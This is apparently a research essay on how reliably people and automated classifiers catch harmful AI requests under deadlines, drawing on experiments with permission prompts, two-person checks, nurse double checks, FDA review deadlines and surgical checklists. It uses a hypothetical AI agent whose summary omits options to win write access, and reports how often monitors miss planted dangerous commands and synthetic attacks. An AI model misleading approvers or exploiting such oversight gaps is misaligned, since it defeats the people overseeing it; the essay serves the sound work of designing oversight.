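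| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, many of whom had no time left to use it. With thirty minutes, those who got it at the end did better, although no two groups differed significantly. People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra twenty minutes. They added almost no arguments beyond those the chatbot had given them, while people who started alone added about two. With thirty minutes, people with constant access also remembered less of the documents than people with no chatbot, and were worse at judging which documents to trust.

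This evidence suggests that an engineer with ten minutes might do best to start with the agent's summary, while one with a whole evening should start with the error log. But Zhi and colleagues never saw their chatbot misrepresent a document in testing, and it had no stake in the council's decision. The launch-eve summary omits at least two options and is written to support a request. The essay scores don't measure how well someone in a hurry would notice those problems.

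### When more is at stake

In another part of Haduong and Smith's experiment, participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. With this penalty, they spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 lay people diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, with no time limit. An AI advised on 40 pictures and was wrong about 12 of them. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they would lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group was told that it was life-threatening and that they would lose some of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

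The high-stakes group took longer and did worse on the pictures that the AI got wrong. That comparison includes people who would have been wrong without the AI. Median self-reliance, which excludes them, was lower in the high-stakes group (33% versus 42%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Higher stakes may have made people more likely to give up a right answer, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

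In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a picture were more likely to stick with a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who found their own judgment hard to check may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. However, both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so it is unclear whether the stakes felt higher to the high-stakes group. The stricter accuracy target may have mattered as much as the story about the disease.

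Shaw and Nave had more success with a third experiment, in which 450 people took part. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither reward nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but feedback is more likely the cause, since Haduong and Smith's participants had money at stake, got no feedback after the practice round, and didn't improve. An approver seldom learns before the next request whether the last one was harmful, and for many requests nobody ever finds out.

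### Why the results conflict

The effect of time pressure depends partly on whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier experiments that seem to contradict each other. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation after they had made their own decision, and those with more time were more willing to accept it. In both experiments, hurried people tended to stick with the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

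This fits several of the other results. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so in practice they saw the AI's number first, and the countdown increased the weight they gave it. Most of the clinicians' final answers came before the report had ended, and few changed when a recommendation appeared. Haduong and Smith's results fit only in part. Their participants judged each review before seeing the advice, yet time pressure still made some of them more likely to abandon a correct answer. People working alone get this task right only about 55% of the time, so many first judgments may have been low-confidence guesses.

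Time pressure and high stakes also affect people differently. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the same people sped up under a time limit and slowed down when they could lose money. A launch deadline brings both pressures, but none of these experiments combined shorter time and higher stakes in a controlled way while people had AI advice. Assuming that the extra care cancels out the haste would be unsafe, because the extra care produced so little improvement on its own.

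Expertise probably matters too. The pathologists crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, and those with more years of experience gave its estimates less weight. This rate can't be compared with that of the lay people who adopted three-quarters or more of the wrong answers they asked for, because the pathologists' total includes every image on which they and the AI had agreed from the start. The tasks also differed, and no experiment gave the same task to experts and lay people. An engineer can be an expert on the product but know little more than a lay person about the system that tests it.

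### How far this is from an access request

Nobody in these experiments decided on a privilege change or a safety exception. Most of the tasks took less than two minutes, and no patient or product depended on the answer. Shaw called the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" and hopes to run field studies in medicine, law and education (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

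The time pressure was artificial as well. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work face a pile of cases rather than a countdown on each one. Researchers can study real deadlines, such as those for drug approvals, but they can't easily assign them at random.

The AIs in these experiments also gave wrong advice far more often than most approvers would see. They were wrong in a quarter of the recommendations to the clinicians, on 30% of Johnson's pictures and on half of the hotel reviews. An approver who rarely sees a harmful request may well follow bad advice more readily than these participants did. The AIs also had nothing to gain from their advice, whereas an agent that asks for access is advising on its own request. These experiments can't show whether people would trust it less for that reason.

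The experiments also gave participants no way to get more time, whereas the engineer on launch eve can leave the agent's request unanswered and ask the company to move the launch.

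## Experiments on approval, second checks, committing first and waiting

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on approval in which each person worked alone and faced a stream of permission prompts. Experiments on second checks, judging before seeing advice, and enforced delay are mostly older, and used simulated cockpits, control rooms and hospital wards as well as online tasks.

### One person and one dangerous command

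Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier that checks an agent's actions in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

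| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most to anyone who plans to have a person review what an automatic check lets through. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. At their average rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

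The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the planted command at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to meet it late, part of the drop reflects differences between testers. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Turan's simulated reviewer never fell below 20% even when tired, which is higher than the testers' rate at the start.

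Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison and gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so the 89% is hard to judge. One customer reports a block in only about a tenth of its sessions, but that figure can't be used to work out how many of the blocks were mistaken. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about Anthropic's results the next day. He agreed that the classifier works better than asking people to approve every step, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. The classifier also has to stop people who deliberately try to get around it. It missed 12% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

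Unlike the engineer in the launch-eve case, the testers in the experiment had no real deadline, were not working on their own projects, and did not need anyone else to approve the command. They had little to lose by clicking "approve" in a disposable test environment, so the engineer might read more carefully than they did. But she also wants the repair to go ahead, which the testers had no particular reason to want, and that might make her less careful. A single request for write access at eight in the evening may get more attention than the sixtieth routine command of the afternoon, and Anthropic's usage data show that people push back much more often on a whole plan than on a single command. The 13.6% figure therefore can't be applied directly to her.

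According to the formula for two reviewers, requiring approval from two testers like these would stop roughly 25% of dangerous commands if their misses were unrelated, and roughly 20% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. This assumes that each tester tries as hard as someone working alone, but several experiments have found that people try less hard when someone else is also checking.

### A second person watching the same machine

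The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s, with students flying simulated flights on a desktop computer. In *Automation*, she first compared students who had an automated aid announcing events with students who had only the gauges and the map. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid had largely stopped looking for anything it didn't mention. Someone reading an agent's summary might likewise overlook the stored scores if the summary leaves them out.

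Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students who flew alone and 48 crews of two. The pilot in each crew worked the controls. The copilot watched for the same events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other work. The aid missed six events and gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted. Everyone was told beforehand that the gauges were always right.

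On average, participants missed 1.9 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.3 of the wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen didn't help, and neither did telling people in training that they must verify. Only explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped. People who had that training obeyed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

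These participants were students completing a worksheet. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a companion experiment with professional pilots at NASA's Ames centre, but that experiment had no lone pilots for comparison. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports that a 2001 study of aircrews by Skitka's collaborator Kathleen Mosier and colleagues also found no obvious advantage for teams.

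Cymek and colleagues directly measured who checked what, which Skitka had not recorded when counting errors. They had 36 people, nearly all students, supervise a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could click to check each one against the raw readings. Some believed they were solely responsible, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

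People working alone checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Each pair covered 125 on average, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. Two people who each checked as often as those working alone, with no tendency to skip the same diagnoses, would have covered about 137, so the pairs lost roughly half of the gain expected from a second person. The difference between 125 and 112 wasn't statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit entirely. That conclusion is a little strong, since an experiment with so few pairs could easily miss a modest benefit. The trend over time is more worrying, because people with a partner checked less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

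The automation never failed in that experiment, but it did in the two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' catches combined, the pairs did no better than one person. But when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as a lone worker, and the pairs did better than one person.

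This is probably the most useful result for designing a two-person rule. Recording two names in a log doesn't quite reproduce the condition that worked, because approvers may never expect anyone to tell them what they missed. A company could create that expectation by occasionally planting a fake harmful request, as Anthropic's vendor did, and giving each approver their own score.

### Two nurses and one syringe

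Hospitals offer a closer parallel to approvals, because many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first can give them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) supports the practice when staff use it sparingly. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* defines a check as independent only if two people check separately and neither knows what the other found. The check is not independent if a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

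Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and critical-care nurses on a simulated patient with sepsis. The scenario contained two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that didn't suit the patient's weight. ISMP reports that single checks caught the wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks caught it every time. Single checks caught the dose error 9% of the time, and double checks caught it 33% of the time.

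Both improvements are larger than the two-reviewer formula predicts for unrelated misses, which would give detection rates of 79% for the vial and 17% for the dose. Perhaps two nurses who talk over a doubt do better than two who work apart, or perhaps the trial was too small to compare rates this precisely. Berdot and Sabatier, in *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, called for studies with more statistical power. The gap between the two errors is more striking. Anyone who reads the label can see a wrong vial, but noticing a wrong dose requires redoing the calculation, and two-thirds of the double checks missed it. A wrong file name in an agent's request is like the wrong vial, while the danger that write access poses to the stored scores is more like the wrong dose.

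*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a larger trial published in March 2026, reports on 82 nurses from two children's hospitals who gave medicines in 41 two-hour simulations with 640 chances to catch a planted error. Each pair of nurses used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. They caught 66% of errors with single checks and 78% with double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

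If one nurse misses 34% and two miss 22%, the two-reviewer formula implies a correlation of about 0.5. That happens to match THERP's "high dependence" level. The agreement is worth something, though not a great deal. The figure of 0.5 lumps together shared blind spots and reduced effort, and the average hides a sharp split by experience:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
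| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |

The drop among the less experienced nurses could be chance. If it is real, shared blind spots can't explain it, because even two people with identical blind spots catch as much as one of them alone. Someone must have been checking less carefully, and in the trial less experienced nurses did catch 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a double check. They may have assumed that the second nurse would find anything they missed. On launch eve, a junior engineer who knows that a senior colleague will also look at the request is in a similar position.

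These results suggest that some older claims for double checking were too generous. ISMP calculates that a second check can cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%, based on studies, mainly in pharmacies, where second checks caught 95% of errors. The pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial missed more than a fifth of errors. The older evidence was also limited. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found thirteen studies, ten of them observational.

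Staff often skip much of the check as well. In the hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. About half verified the dose, and each of the other six items was completed by fewer than 30%.

Telling people exactly what to check seems to help. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP cites, second nurses noticed that they had the wrong patient 15% of the time with one checklist and 80% of the time with another that included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. Skitka's on-screen "Verify" had no such effect, presumably because it didn't specify what to verify. On an approval form, a question about which files the agent could overwrite is closer to the better checklist than "Have you reviewed this request?", which resembles Skitka's prompt.

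According to ISMP, double checks are good at catching one person's slips, such as an arithmetic mistake, because a second person will rarely make the same one. They are worse at catching errors that come from the surroundings, such as a confusing label, because the second person sees the same label. This warning applies especially to AI summaries.

### Several AI reviewers

AIs could do the second check instead, since they don't get bored or defer to a senior colleague. For example, a company could ask three of them to review the agent's request and show the engineer their verdicts. She would then have to decide how much to rely on their agreement.

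In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use advice from a panel of AIs. The part of the study that varied the panel's size had 260 participants. Each person made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. For each one, they recorded their own answer, saw the answers and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

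Three AIs were slightly better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. On reoffending, the size of the panel made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect than their number. Tsuchiya and Baba measured how often people who were right at first stuck to their answer when most of a three-AI panel was wrong:

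| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI was associated with a large increase in self-reliance, but the dissent may not have caused it, because agreement was not assigned at random. The AIs agreed when a person's profile pointed strongly one way, and participants with the right answer may already have felt less sure of it on those profiles. With five AIs, a four-to-one split also reduced people's tendency to follow the majority on two of the tasks. A three-to-two split mostly left them less confident, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

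Following a unanimous panel was often sensible here, since the AIs were usually right when they all agreed. But AIs, like human reviewers, can share mistakes. If three AIs were each wrong 30% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on fewer than 3% of questions. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they very likely shared more errors than that. Three copies of one language model that read the same summary would probably share even more.

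Giving AI reviewers different material to read should help, as it should with human approvers, and using models from different developers might help too. The company should also show the engineer any dissent instead of reporting a majority vote. It could let a single objection stop the request, but this would cause more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly stopped 5% of harmless requests, together they would stop about 14%, assuming their false alarms were independent.

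Making the AIs seem more human doesn't appear to matter much. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers faces, names and a chatty tone, accuracy and reliance stayed about the same.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The order in which one person reads things can also make her judgment more independent. If the engineer forms a view from the error log before she opens the agent's summary, the summary is less likely to shape what she looks for.

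Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with pictures of meals in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others faced one of three obstacles, which Buçinca and colleagues call "cognitive forcing functions": they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while shown a message that the AI was processing the image.

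When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who met an obstacle. With obstacles, the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI chose it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

People who met an obstacle must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right, because the two groups with AI did about equally well across all questions (56% and 57%). The published averages imply scores of about 67% with an obstacle and 72% without one in those cases, though with a good deal of sampling error. The case for an obstacle would be much weaker if an agent's advice were wrong only once in a hundred times. By the same rough arithmetic, the obstacle would then be worthwhile only if following bad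 advice did about 25 times as much harm as failing to follow good advice. That seems plausible for write access to a live test system, but not for permission to list the files in a folder.

People's opinions of the designs didn't reliably reflect how well they worked. People who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use the system often, did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user preference could easily pick the least safe one.

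*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) tested when to show people an AI's findings in radiology. Participants saw them either at the start or only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure made them more independent of the AI but no better at telling its good advice from its bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

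That last result complicates combining the safeguards. An engineer who has written down that a change is safe may feel less need to consult anyone if an AI reviewer then objects. A second approval required by the system avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on her wanting one.

More recent experiments suggest that people often abandon a correct first answer after seeing advice that contradicts it. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment answered before seeing any advice. When a single AI contradicted a correct answer, people kept it only 49% of the time on questions about income, 56% on dating and 73% on reoffending. Johnson's participants also gave their own diagnosis first, and they kept a correct one less than half the time. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so these figures can't show how much committing first helped.

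People could change those first answers freely. A release process can require more than a yes or no. On the eve of the launch, the engineer could read only the log, then write down what she thinks the fault is, what access the repair needs and what the repair could damage. If she changed her mind after reading the summary, she would have to say which of these points had changed. None of the experiments here tested this procedure, but it would at least give the second approver something to examine besides the agent's own account.

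### Making people wait

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other two obstacles, with no significant differences among the three. Buçinca and colleagues expected the wait to help because people would form their own idea during it, and participants could see the picture of the meal the whole time. A delay might help much less if people had nothing to look at while they waited.

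Rastogi and colleagues, who found that extra time helps people move away from a wrong AI prediction, treat time as a resource to ration. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) draws on a theory that moving away from a first number takes effort, so someone short of time may reasonably stop too close to it. Their first experiment tested how different amounts of time affect this. They then designed a way of allocating time and tried it in a second experiment. Such a scheme can let people spend longer on doubtful advice and less on the rest.

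Making the wait longer for doubtful advice depends on knowing which advice is doubtful. An AI's own confidence is one possible signal, but an agent that has confidently misread an error log would then get the shortest wait. For a privilege change, it seems safer to set the wait by how much damage the change could do and how hard it would be to undo.

All of these delays are far shorter than a cooling-off period. Economists have tested longer delays, though not on safety decisions. Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova found that people deciding between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later chose more patiently when they had to wait between learning about the options and choosing. The choice between launching tomorrow and launching next week with a completed test is roughly similar.

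Jörg Oechssler and colleagues imposed a 24-hour wait in an online bargaining game, in which one player proposes how to split a prize and both get nothing if the other refuses. When the prize was a set of lottery tickets for large sums, people refused unfair offers less often after the wait. When the prize was cash, the wait made no real difference.

In the game, a refusal made in anger costs both players money, so fewer refusals count as an improvement. But fewer refusals could be harmful when someone is deciding whether to approve a request. An engineer who turns down the agent's request in the evening, partly out of irritation, might grant it the next morning only because she has calmed down, without having learned anything new. A company could guard against that by applying the wait only to approvals, so that a refusal takes effect at once and stands until somebody brings new evidence.

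## Field data on deadlines and second checks

The people in these experiments knew they were being studied, and few had much to lose. Drug regulators, nurses, surgeons and radiologists work with real deadlines and compulsory second checks, and researchers have compared patient outcomes. But the researchers can seldom control who hurries or who checks, so cause is harder to establish.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

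For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limit when it reviewed a new drug. Congress then passed a law under which drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA must complete nine in ten of them by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first and ten from 1997. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many deadlines.

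The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug depends on when the company submitted its application, so researchers can compare drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. If rushing makes reviews worse, the drugs approved shortly before their deadlines should have more safety problems once they are on sale.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, replied in the same journal with evidence that the result was not robust.

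Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more years of data. The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA acted. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjustment for factors such as the disease and priority status.

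*FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) reports that FDA staff later revisited the question with more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict safety withdrawals or new boxed warnings. However, only 11 of these drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons and only 30 had received new boxed warnings, so the staff could easily have missed a real effect. With so few withdrawals, the earlier estimate of 6.9 could just as easily be much too high.

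Even a firm association would not establish the cause, because nobody chose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. A drug with clean trial results might be approved in eight months, while one with worrying results takes the full ten. Any later problems with the second drug would then reflect the drug rather than the rush. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at a similar point in the review before deadlines existed, and the results were similar to those of their other comparison. This makes the length of the review a less likely explanation, although the drugs and safety monitoring also changed between the two periods.

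Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when a deadline leaves little time to settle the label warnings and the plans for managing risk. A hurried reviewer may be right that patients should have the drug and still get the dose or the warnings wrong. The engineer on launch eve could likewise be right to grant access but too rushed to limit it to one file or set an expiry time.

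### Approvals before holidays

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays, although no law sets regulators a deadline at the end of December. December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in a group that included the EU, Japan and China, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while Asian approvals rose before Lunar New Year but not before Thanksgiving. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an annual target doesn't explain the December surge. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

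Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the US and the EU. The US figure is only weakly significant when comparing drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. For drugs approved in the last ten days of a month, the increase was just over 20% in the US but only about 8% in the EU.

Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year, and found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. They also checked whether companies time risky applications to fall due in a busy December. Drugs approved in December had more adverse effects than usual, but drugs due for a decision in December did not. The drugs approved in December also tended to have more adverse effects in years when that month accounted for a larger share of approvals.

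This is probably better evidence about hurry than the deadline studies, since the date of Thanksgiving has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is. Adverse-effect reports are still a rough measure because popular drugs generate more of them, though adjusting for market size in the US made little difference. Nobody watched the reviewers work, so the data can't show what they skipped.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate that the December rush causes at least 1,400 deaths a year in the US and the EU. They start with 77 December drugs a year and about 1,200 reports per drug, treat 20% of those reports as excess, and count 7.6% of the excess as deaths. The estimate is very rough, since a report that names a drug doesn't establish that the drug caused the death. It also leaves out any patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. They accept that hurrying could do more good than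 harm if regulators are generally too cautious, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December.

Reviewers could also finish their pending reviews by rejecting drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers lean towards approval because people judge regulators by the number of drugs they approve, and because companies protest at once about a rejection while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. An approver in a technology company faces a similar imbalance. If the engineer refuses the agent's request, the repair stops that evening, but if the engineer approves it and a test score is overwritten, nobody may notice for months.

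One proposed remedy is a "holding tank" for drugs approved just before a holiday or year-end. They would be evaluated once more afterwards, perhaps in early January, before going on sale. Similarly, a company could review every safety exception approved just before a launch again before it takes effect.

### Double checks on a children's ward

Hospital records usually show that two nurses signed for a drug, but not how they checked it. Observers therefore followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

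The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these, but only 36 of the checks, covering 1% of the doses, were independent. In the rest, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the name of the drug. The hospital's policy explained independence in detail and included a flow chart, so vague rules don't seem to have been the problem.

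The numbers of errors per 100 doses were:

| | Double-checked | Not fully double-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 |

For doses that required a double check, checking made no detectable difference to the odds of an error. This is consistent with the two-reviewer formula if the nurses' misses had a correlation close to 1, which is plausible when one nurse tells the other what to expect. But only 231 of these doses lacked a full double check, so the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of an error could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher with a check. If nurses mostly skipped the check on doses they considered safe, the comparison would also understate the benefit of checking.

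When the check was optional, nurses did it about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have asked for the check themselves. But nurses who chose to double-check were also less likely to be multitasking. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for multitasking but couldn't adjust for how careful each nurse was.

A double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The hospital spent many hours on these checks without evidence that the compulsory ones prevented errors. There were too few independent checks to judge whether they worked, but the randomised trial described earlier found that they do catch more errors.

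Pressure may make double checks less effective. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 drug errors in simulated emergencies that a double check could still have caught, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake.

Older research was somewhat more favourable to double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications, though the original researchers doubted that such a small effect was clinically important. They relied on charts and incident reports, whereas the observers in Sydney found about 600 errors per 1,000 doses, roughly 200 times as many. Much of that gap must come from differences in definitions and patients,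 but a company that counts only reported incidents could also badly underestimate how many errors its approvers miss.

Hospitals also differ in how many drugs they double-check. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check did not have significantly higher odds than units that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing the errors. Perhaps the units that checked only high-risk drugs had introduced those checks after many errors, or were more willing to report errors.

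The 2019 review of thirteen double-checking studies concluded that the evidence was insufficient. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable for the most dangerous drugs, but it doesn't justify 107 hours of primed checks per 1,000 doses.

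### What nurses say about skipping checks

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten the check and what might change this. Many of the reasons are practical. In a British survey of 48 children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that a second nurse was often unavailable. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked 97% of the relevant drugs in the medication room, where colleagues were already gathered, but only 80% at the bedside, where they had to fetch someone.

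Nurses also decide for themselves which checks matter. Nurses in Dutch hospitals told researchers they were less likely to ask for a check when they knew the drug well, and more likely when the dose was hard to calculate or the patient had a complicated illness. Sometimes the second nurse checked only afterwards. These are often sensible ways to save time, but they depend on the nurse recognising which dose is risky. An engineer who thinks a request is routine would likewise see no need to ask a colleague to check it, and she might think it routine only because an AI agent described it that way in a summary.

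Australian nurses were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues, so checks may be weakest in close, experienced teams. Junior nurses there also checked less when they saw senior nurses skipping checks. In New Zealand, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones, and some had trouble finding an approachable colleague to ask.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, in which people may give reasons that sound acceptable. Observation supports at least part of it. Researchers in both Britain and Australia found that nurses double-checked more consistently at weekends, which nurses associate with fewer interruptions. In that respect, the eve of a launch is closer to a busy weekday.

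### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist requires the whole team to pause three times: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. During these pauses, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covers eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a surgical checklist. It compares about 3,700 operations before the change with about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with major complications fell from 11% to 7%. Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory.

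*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance. The checklist may have saved some lives, since the data are compatible with a 20% fall in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

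The surgeon Lucian Leape's explanation in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published alongside the Ontario results, was that many teams probably weren't really using the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon keeps working. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had local leaders who trained the staff, and researchers who collected data on what the teams did. Even there, only 57% of operations included all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, up from 34% before.

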